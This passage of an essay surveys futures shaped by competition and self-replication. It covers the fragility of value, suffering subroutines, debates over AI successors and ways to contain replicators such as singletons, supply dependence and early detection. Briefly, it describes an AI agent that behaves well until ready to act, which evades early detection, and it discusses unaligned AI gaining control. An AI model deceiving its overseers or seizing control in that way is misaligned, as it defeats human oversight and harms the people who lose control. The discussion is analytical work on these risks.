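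One argument is that people in such a world might make moral errors and never notice them. They might own digital minds that ought to be free. They might ban whatever is most valuable, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They might fill space with "happiness machines" when knowledge and friendship also matter, or spend resources on knowledge and friendship when only happiness matters. There is often no choice that every reasonable moral view would approve of.

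MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the future's value is something like a product of many factors. If there are five, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half that value. If the factors were averaged instead, about 70% of futures would reach half the 99.9th-percentile value. Nearly all of the pessimism in this model therefore comes from multiplying the factors.

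They also argue from scale. If twice the resources can do twice the good, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible in the part of the universe we can affect. Even a society that used all the galaxies would have to devote most of their resources to something close to the single best use to achieve most of what is possible, because some uses of matter are probably far more valuable than others.

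The natural way to avoid this is to put a ceiling on value, low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star is already more than halfway to it. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could then waste most of its resources and still come close to the maximum. But if good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, using just one part in 10²² of those resources for something bad would create a whole star system's worth of bad things, enough to bring the future's value below half the maximum.

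Subtracting the bad things from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this view makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, but they find its other implications strange. For example, if joy and misery exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

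They show that many precise moral theories are hard to satisfy, but they consider only theories that rank every pair of futures on a single scale. Someone who thinks some futures can't be compared may not have to accept the result. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against calling a future barren because it is worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one. Our own world might be worth no more than that even if all its suffering were gone.

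The essay also changes the estimate of how much would be lost if the alien civilisation won. If people would have used the galaxies almost perfectly, losing them to rod-setters is a disaster. If people would have achieved 3% of the best possible outcome and the rod-setters achieve 1%, most of the potential would have been wasted either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that humanity will do badly, though. People might work out what is best and aim for it, which nobody in the copy world could do.

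### Would the winners feel anything?

The copy world and the empty economy seem worthless mainly because nobody in them feels anything. In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) argues that the central conflict in ethics is between conscious beings that care how experiences feel and "pure replicators" that don't. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that puts everything into surviving and reproducing, and is indifferent to its own and others' feelings. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of the term because it excludes machines with no intelligence.

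Suppose a replicator needs a controller for its mining robots and can choose from three designs. One uses 100 watts and is miserable, one uses 101 watts and feels nothing, and one uses 103 watts and enjoys its work. A pure replicator picks the miserable one because it uses the least power. An agent that cares about feelings might choose the one that enjoys its work, but the extra three watts would leave it slightly less energy for copying itself. Gómez-Emilsson expects such agents to lose to pure replicators in the long run unless caring about feelings also helps them reproduce.

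If the figures for the miserable design and the happy one were swapped, the same replicator would fill the universe with happy controllers, still without aiming at happiness. The outcome depends on which kind of mind does a job most efficiently. Gómez-Emilsson describes the luckiest universe as one where pleasant experience is always the most efficient way to process information, and the unluckiest as one where only suffering is. He thinks it much more likely that each would be useful for some tasks.

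This assumes that experience has a function. Pleasure and pain must have helped animals survive and reproduce, or at least not hindered them too much, since evolution produced them. But evolution could only modify brains that already existed, while engineers can build systems in other ways. *Consciousness, natural and artificial* (2025) argues that artificial systems would gain nothing from being conscious. If so, and if consciousness uses any extra resources, competition would tend to lead to the empty economy.

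The empty economy would also be likely if computers can't be conscious at all. *Costs of Embodiment* defends the Qualia Research Institute's view that digital sentience is much harder to create than it looks. The institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, proposes that consciousness depends on the structure of electromagnetic fields. On that theory, a program that copied every calculation in a happy brain might still feel nothing.

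In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett gives two reasons to expect that unaligned AIs would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Barnett also points out that several leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could copy.

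Octopuses are good evidence that consciousness isn't unique to humans. They are weaker evidence that computers could be conscious, because octopuses, like humans, think with neurons. Nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, so nobody could distinguish an economy with no conscious participants from a thriving civilisation by watching it trade.

Adding up the value of such worlds is also difficult. Gómez-Emilsson assumes that how good an experience feels is an objective quantity that science could eventually measure. Without that assumption, his contrast between caring and indifferent agents still makes sense, but his formula for choosing between designs cannot be applied.

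### Worlds that are worse than nothing

On many views, a universe of unconscious machines has a value of zero. If the machines can suffer and do, the value is below zero, and an empty universe would be better. Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, has long argued that people neglect this possibility. He uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger program that might have something like pain.

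Pain may be an efficient way to teach a system what to avoid. An agent that builds billions of worker robots might give them something like pain for that reason, just as natural selection gave it to animals. The agent could do this out of indifference, without any cruel intent, like a farmer who keeps hens in small cages because small cages are cheap.

How much suffering a future full of self-replicating machines would contain depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a detailed model of oneself, most worker robots wouldn't suffer. If simple learning systems can suffer even a little, that future might contain more pain than all of Earth's history. If there were 10²⁰ machines, each with a 1% chance of having a life as bad as a wretched human one, the expected number of such lives would be 10¹⁸.

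Such figures alone don't show that the copy world would be worse than nothing, because there is also some chance that the machines are happy. If pleasure and pain were equally likely and equally strong, the two would cancel out. Someone would have to argue that hard-working replicators would suffer more than they enjoyed, or that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Tomasik holds a version of the second view. Many people share it to some degree, since few would accept an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of the greatest joy.

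Tomasik's work also suggests that an AI with goals close to human values could be much worse than one with unrelated goals, contrary to the impression the fragility argument can give. An AI that aims to make paperclips has no special reason to create minds, but one that aims to create human minds, with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for them, might create trillions of miserable people. Human control doesn't rule out vast suffering either, since people might take wild animals to other planets or run simulations of minds without caring how those minds feel.

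### Is it just prejudice?

Hanson suspects that much of this worry is a fear of anyone different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI to be more violent and to have worthless goals. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong. He argues that AI systems will be fairly similar to us because they will fill jobs designed for people and face the same laws, and that future humans will be very different from us even without AI. On this view, fearing AI descendants more than human ones is mere partiality, and Hanson writes that "'hate' and 'intolerance' aren't overly strong terms" for it.

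In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith finds the part of this argument about AI weak. A system can do a job well without sharing its employer's values. Laws restrain people partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore them, but AI systems that hold most of the power might be. Carlsmith also denies that people who worry about AI are prejudiced against silicon, since people like Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about a computer's welfare.

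Hanson takes the part about human descendants more seriously. He says values have changed much more through competition, accident and new technology than through careful thought. An ancient Greek might be appalled by us, yet we are glad that the Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Hanson expects people ten generations from now to have values very different from ours.

Carlsmith answers that this gladness proves very little, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with other values instead. If we set off a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but a long conversation might have changed his mind. In that case, fixing our values would have been a mistake by his own standards.

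Hanson can't give this reply, because he doubts that reason had much to do with the change. But if our descendants' values would horrify us even after we understood them, it is hard to see why we should welcome them. Hanson's point might equally be a reason to worry about human descendants too. Carlsmith still thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about one generation trying to control what all later ones value.

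Hanson's charge of prejudice is strongest in defence of the alien civilisation, whose members could fairly complain that we disliked them for being strange. It has almost no force in defence of the copy world or the empty economy, because nobody there has a point of view, so there is nobody to be prejudiced against.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, goes further than Hanson and welcomes AI successors. He has argued in talks and interviews that succession is inevitable because no authority can stop everyone from building superintelligent machines, and because the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the most power. He suggests that people could see these machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

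Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good, just as death is not good merely because nobody can avoid it. The comparison with offspring also assumes that our successors would be conscious, which is the hardest question. Parents can be proud of a child who chooses an unexpected career because the child is a conscious being with a life of their own. Carlsmith's remark that "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check" applies to Sutton as well as to Hanson. People need some account of what they are tolerating, and Sutton's argument would apply equally to the alien civilisation and to the economy with no conscious beings in it.

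In 2018, Paul Christiano tried to say which AI successors would be acceptable. He distrusts the comparison between such successors and our children. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says people picture machines spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, but it is "just as realistic to imagine automated PepsiCo" doing its own strange version of maximising profit.

Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's own welfare matters from the question of whether its goals would lead to a good universe. People who sympathise with an AI tend to confuse the two. A paperclip maximiser might be conscious and deserve kind treatment, but it would use its power to make paperclips, not more paperclip maximisers. Christiano also worries that companies will build AI systems that are very good at *seeming* to deserve sympathy.

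Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and AI that does what people want is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. Few systems would pass, but Christiano thinks some might, such as a civilisation that had evolved inside a realistic simulation of the Earth. We have little reason to think that we are much better than intelligent life that evolved from a nearly identical starting point.

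Christiano was very unsure how valuable it would be for AI systems that don't share human aims to flourish on their own terms. If forced to guess, he said it might recover a quarter of the value lost by failing to build AI that does share them, but that further thought could move his estimate to zero or to more than 90%. He would still prefer AI that leaves people in control, because they could then think for longer and hand over control later if that seemed right. Carlsmith worries more than Christiano about how tightly people might try to hold that control, but he also wants to leave room for moral progress.

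Barnett makes the strongest case that the difference between such a future and one that people control might be small. He argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. On this view, satisfying a mind that enjoys making paperclips counts just as satisfying a man who wants a luxury watch does. He also argues that most humans don't aim to maximise total wellbeing. They mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so even in a future that people control, the number of conscious minds would depend mostly on which machines were cheapest to run.

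A comment on *On the fragility of values* supports part of this. Nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, but the modern world produces a great deal of it. Happiness could likewise be a by-product of an economy organised for other purposes.

But by-products may be a very small part of what is possible. Suppose the best uses of matter create 10,000 times as much wellbeing as ordinary ones, and only 1% of people's resources go to those uses. That 1% would produce about 100 times as much wellbeing as the other 99%. So it isn't enough for Barnett to show that few people are utilitarians, because a small minority could produce most of the value. He also replies that AI systems trained on human writing might include a similar minority. Nobody knows whether they would, or whether that minority would control any resources.

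### Three ways of not wanting a future

Much of this disagreement arises because people can mean different things when they say humans would not want a future. They might mean that people today would reject it, that people today would still reject it after long and well-informed reflection, or that it would contain nothing of value from any point of view.

| World | People as they are now | People after reflection | Value to those who live there |
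|---|---|---|---|
| Copy world | Reject it | Almost certainly reject it | None, or less than none if the machines can suffer |
| Empty economy | Might accept it, because it looks like progress | Probably reject it if they learn that nobody is conscious | None, on most views |
| Alien civilisation | Probably reject it | Could go either way | High or terrible, depending on how their lives feel |

The empty economy is the clearest example of a future that people might accept even though it has no value. Suppose people replace their dying relatives with programs that talk and joke exactly as the relatives did. The programs say they are happy, so more people choose to become programs, until everyone has. If the programs feel nothing, then nobody is left to experience anything, even though each step was popular. Surveys would not reveal the mistake, because the programs would still report being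 satisfied.

Even here, whether the outcome is bad depends on one's theory of value. Some utilitarians value the satisfaction of preferences rather than pleasant experiences, and Barnett notes that consciousness may not matter much on their view. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Anyone who agrees might find some value in the empty economy's theorems and cities, but would find less in the copy world, which contains only copies of the same machine.

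People could make the opposite mistake about the alien civilisation. Most would be dismayed to hear that the galaxies will belong to beings who care only about iron rods. But if those beings have friendships, enjoy their work and are glad to be alive, much in that future would be good for them, and people might come to agree after enough thought. It would still be a missed opportunity on the demanding views that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because it would fall far short of the best possible future.

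For people alive when the process begins, how it takes over may matter more than any of this. Barnett thinks the main reason human extinction would be bad is that everyone living would die, and that the deaths of billions from old age over several decades are nearly as bad. Others think the end of humanity would be a much greater loss than the individual deaths, because it would also end every project and culture that people hoped would outlast them. On either view, a happy alien civilisation that began by killing everyone would have done something terrible. This objection would not apply to a civilisation that grew up around a distant star and never came here.

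## What could stop or contain such a process

People might still stop a process that would otherwise fill the future with something they reject. The fourth premise in the case for concern is that nobody does so in time. People might have to destroy every copy of a self-copying machine to stop it. They could redirect competition only by changing what it rewards.

### Changing what competition rewards

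Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents (those that spend some resources on things worth having for their own sake) if selection disfavors them. People could prevent more single-minded rivals from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest.

He thinks the first would fail because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and he sees no ethical way to remove them. More like them would appear as minds learned, grew and combined, unless society banned nearly all experimentation.

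The second option has precedent, because laws and customs already affect who prospers. A government could forbid people to outsource their mental abilities, but it would lose a lot of useful work. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most productive. He would leave most other agents alone, since even robots that feel nothing could make eudaemonic agents richer.

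Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals each own half of a country's wealth. The eudaemonic half grows by 1% a year and the other half by 2%. If the government takes 0.5% of the rivals' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both halves grow by 1.5% and the shares stay equal. A slightly higher tax would increase the eudaemonic share.

Suppose a neighbouring country starts with the same total wealth but has no eudaemonic agents and no such tax. It grows by 2% a year, and after a thousand years it is about 136 times richer than the first country. Selection still favours the same traits, but it now acts on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom adds that governments might foresee this and drop their protections long before they fell behind.

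He concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could keep such a policy going. But falling behind ends the policy only if a richer country can take what the poorer one has, so a small country that nobody could invade might keep its musicians forever.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists secure defence as one of three ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The term doesn't cover competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, or a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied.

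His historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and gradually displaced them, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker. No one chose this for humanity, and nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide refusal to farm.

One way to stop such a process is a world government that bans practices people don't want, however competitive they are. Political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, which suggests that a world government might come next, but none has ever existed. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough for conquest, since nuclear weapons make North Korea hard to overrun even though its economy is a twentieth the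 size of South Korea's.

Strong cooperation without a world government could also stop or contain such a process. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Rival states find this harder, because they hide information and can't be sure others will keep their promises. They could deposit money they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty.

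But they would have to trust the robots. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because such systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

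The third way to escape competition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The distances in space might protect settlers in the same way, although Assadi says it is unclear whether far-future technology will favour defence.

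He gives no probabilities for the three conditions. Instead, he offers a formula for readers to use with their own:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these three conditions a 50% chance must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get that minimum below 1%, they would need to be about 78% confident in each condition, even assuming the earlier ones had failed. That much confidence is hard to justify, since a world that couldn't form a government might also be bad at cooperating.

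The formula assumes that competition will certainly decide the future if all three conditions fail. It also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance of avoiding both.

Assadi and Bostrom disagree less than their lists suggest. Bostrom's singleton could be a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces, so it covers much of what Assadi means by strong cooperation. The main difference is defence. If it is strong enough, people can protect what they value without anyone controlling the whole world.

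### The danger of a bad singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. A singleton would need these powers to redirect selection, but they would also make a tyrannical one very hard to remove.

Today, people can leave a badly run country, and its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, or inspire reform by their success. A bad singleton would have no neighbours. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive. If AI can preserve an institution's values for millions of years, as *AGI and Lock-in* argues, it can preserve terrible values too.

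The decision to create a singleton depends heavily on how terrible the worst government could be. Suppose, using invented values, that a good singleton is worth 1 and unguided competition 0.4. If a bad singleton is worth 0, creating a singleton is a good bet as long as the chance that it turns out bad is below 60%. If a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good, and so worth −1, that chance has to be below 30%. It would have to be lower still if competition usually produced something fairly good.

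Waiting to form a singleton has an advantage, because people could still form one later but might never be able to undo it. But waiting is also risky because, as Assadi points out, competition can change what people want, so those who eventually choose a direction may no longer share our reasons for choosing.

A singleton could also do very little. Bostrom describes one that enforces a few basic rules and is almost undetectable in daily life. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it in case one of them goes wrong. That would reduce the danger, but a government that can defeat every challenger could later decide to interfere more. Assadi thinks promoting cooperation between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government. Countries can leave a treaty, which makes it safer than a singleton but less reliable.

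### Replicators that depend on a supply

People could make a particular replicator safer without controlling the whole future, for example by leaving out something it needs. In the "broadcast" design that Freitas and Merkle describe, the machine carries no description of itself. A transmitter sends it one instruction at a time, and when the transmission stops, the copying stops too. In the "vitamin" design, the machine needs a part or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. Both designs are safe because people can cut the machine off from something it needs. A large AI model that runs only in its developer's data centres depends on them in a similar way.

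Biologists have engineered bacteria that need a supplied chemical to survive. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* (Gonzalez-Lopez, Overly and colleagues, 2026) describes *E. coli* altered to make an essential protein only in the presence of theophylline, an asthma drug. Of the 29 genes tested, 18 gave strains that died without the drug, though between about 2 and 29 cells per million still grew. Most of these figures were at the limit of what the test could detect, so the true rates may be lower.

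Even a low rate can let many cells escape. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so at a rate of two per million, 2,000 of them could live without the drug. If the cells had two such dependencies that failed independently, only about one in 250 spills of that size would include a cell that could escape both.

Combined biocontainment methods can reduce escapes to one cell in ten billion, according to *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (Bisson, 2025). The US National Institutes of Health suggests a limit of one in 100 million. But a 10,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre would contain about 10¹⁶ cells. Even at one escape in ten billion, a million of them could live without the supplement they are meant to depend on, though many might still die outdoors for other reasons.

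A "kill switch", which makes a cell produce a poison when it leaves the laboratory, is usually less secure than making the cell depend on theophylline. Any mutation that breaks the switch helps the cell survive, whereas a cell that needs theophylline dies without it, even if a mutation destroys the essential gene. Bisson describes a test by Lamb and colleagues in which some yeast cells escaped despite having several copies of a kill switch. In some of them, one copy broke and the cell then replaced a working copy with the broken one. Backups that can fail together give much less protection than independent ones would.

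The greater weakness is that someone can deliberately remove the dependence. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) argue that such engineering could be a strong defence against accidents with mirror bacteria, but that a determined person could reverse it or build mirror bacteria without it. Similarly, a broadcast machine is only as safe as its transmitter, and nothing prevents another designer from storing the instructions on board.

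### Copies that cannot vary

Another method is to stop replicators from evolving. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, worked with Freitas, Merkle and others on safety guidelines for self-copying machines. As Freitas and Merkle explain, the guidelines recommend encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it.

Without encryption, an error in one symbol of a machine's blueprint might change the length of one arm, and a machine with a longer arm might copy itself faster. If the blueprint is encrypted with a suitable code, the same error turns the whole decoded blueprint into nonsense, and the offspring can't work. Storing several copies of the blueprint and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer. Since encryption makes the remaining errors fatal, there are no slightly different working machines for selection to act on.

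This protects only the stored blueprint. An exact copy of a mind that learns can change a great deal once it starts running, and minds that exchange parts can behave in ways nobody predicted. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which someone who plans to alter their own mind first gives trusted friends, or an earlier copy of themselves, the power to reverse the change if the earlier self would not have approved of it. This might work for one alteration at a time, but it would be less reliable against slow drift because the friends could drift too.

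Perfect copying also does not help if the replicator was harmful from the start. A paperclip maximiser that copied itself perfectly would pass its goal on to every copy.

### Defenders in place beforehand

If an uncontrolled replicator escapes, defenders would have to find and destroy it. Freitas's plan against grey goo relied on stockpiles of robots that couldn't copy themselves. Defenders that multiply by eating their targets have trouble destroying all of them, even though they might seem more efficient.

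Cooper and Sweere explain why predators engineered to hunt mirror bacteria might not eliminate them. In a large, well-mixed population, a predator that eats only one kind of prey starves as the prey becomes scarce. Its numbers collapse, and the surviving prey can multiply again. The predator could wipe out its prey in a small or divided area, or if it had something else to eat. Robots with their own power supply would not starve, but someone would have to maintain them through the years when there was nothing to find.

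People have lived with self-copying crops, yeasts and germs for thousands of years, and Freitas and Merkle expect every defence against harmful organisms to have a mechanical counterpart that works at least as well. But many of those defences work by recognising particular molecules, which is why mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Cooper and Sweere think some existing antibiotics would still kill mirror bacteria, but the drugs normally rely on the immune system to clear up what is left, and the immune system might barely respond. Cooper and Sweere also consider it close to hopeless to remove mirror bacteria from the environment once they have spread.

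A defence force that reached everywhere would also be dangerous. Its robots might become the next problem if they could copy themselves, and even if they couldn't, whoever commanded them would have much of the power of a singleton.

### How much time a warning gives

How long defenders have depends on how fast the replicator grows and how early they notice it. Suppose its numbers double every d days, and people notice it when it has reached a fraction f of its final size. It still has log₂(1/f) doublings to go, so the time left is

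d × log₂(1/f).

If a self-replicating process doubles every three days and people notice it at one millionth of its final size, it will reach that size in about 20 more doublings, or 60 days. The table gives the time left for other cases.

| Doubling time | Noticed at one thousandth | Noticed at one millionth | Noticed at one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
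| 3 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

Slower doubling matters more than earlier detection. If the doubling time rises from three days to six, the 60 days become 120. To gain as much from detection alone, people would have to notice the replicator at one trillionth of its final size, when it is a million times smaller than in the 60-day case. Doubling the sensitivity of the instruments would add only three days, and a tenfold increase would add about ten.

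Better detection may still be the easier improvement, because defenders can build better instruments but don't choose how fast the replicator copies itself. But they can slow its growth by removing copies. If the number of copies doubles every three days, removing about 11% of them each day would lengthen the doubling time to six days, and removing about 21% would stop the growth. Defenders who steadily find and remove copies from the start therefore gain much more time than those who only watch.

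The formula gives the time until the replicator reaches its full size, but it may become unstoppable before then. If people can destroy it only while it is below 1% of that size, they have to act before the last 6.6 doublings, which leaves them 40 days instead of 60. They would spend part of that time confirming the alarm and agreeing on what to do.

Early detection is less useful against the other processes. An agent that plans ahead could behave well until it was ready to act, so there might be no early growth to detect. Competition is already visible, but agreeing to change it is hard.

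### Dividing up space in advance

If everyone agreed who owned each star before anyone set out, and kept to the agreement, they would have less reason to race and burn resources as the players in Wei Dai's game do.

An agreement might be needed long before anyone could reach another star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then dominate everyone else without fighting. The essay suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting such seizures. There may be little time to arrange this, because Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists widespread space settlement among several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and have very lasting effects.

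The main difficulty in containing such a process is enforcement. Hanson thinks nobody could protect a claim to an empty star ahead of the frontier, and settlers who care only about spreading would ignore a distant owner. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could also delay wide settlement until it could do this reliably.

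A singleton would need extraordinarily reliable probes. If it sent out four billion and each had a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying, about 4,000 would disobey, and each of those could start its own lineage. The singleton could wait for better technology and lose access to very few galaxies, but only if nobody else could leave first.

Rival powers would find an agreement easiest to enforce before anyone launches, while they still live in one solar system. They could inspect one another's probes and watch for large construction projects. A swarm of solar collectors built with material from Mercury would be very hard to hide, although a small probe launched without one might escape notice.
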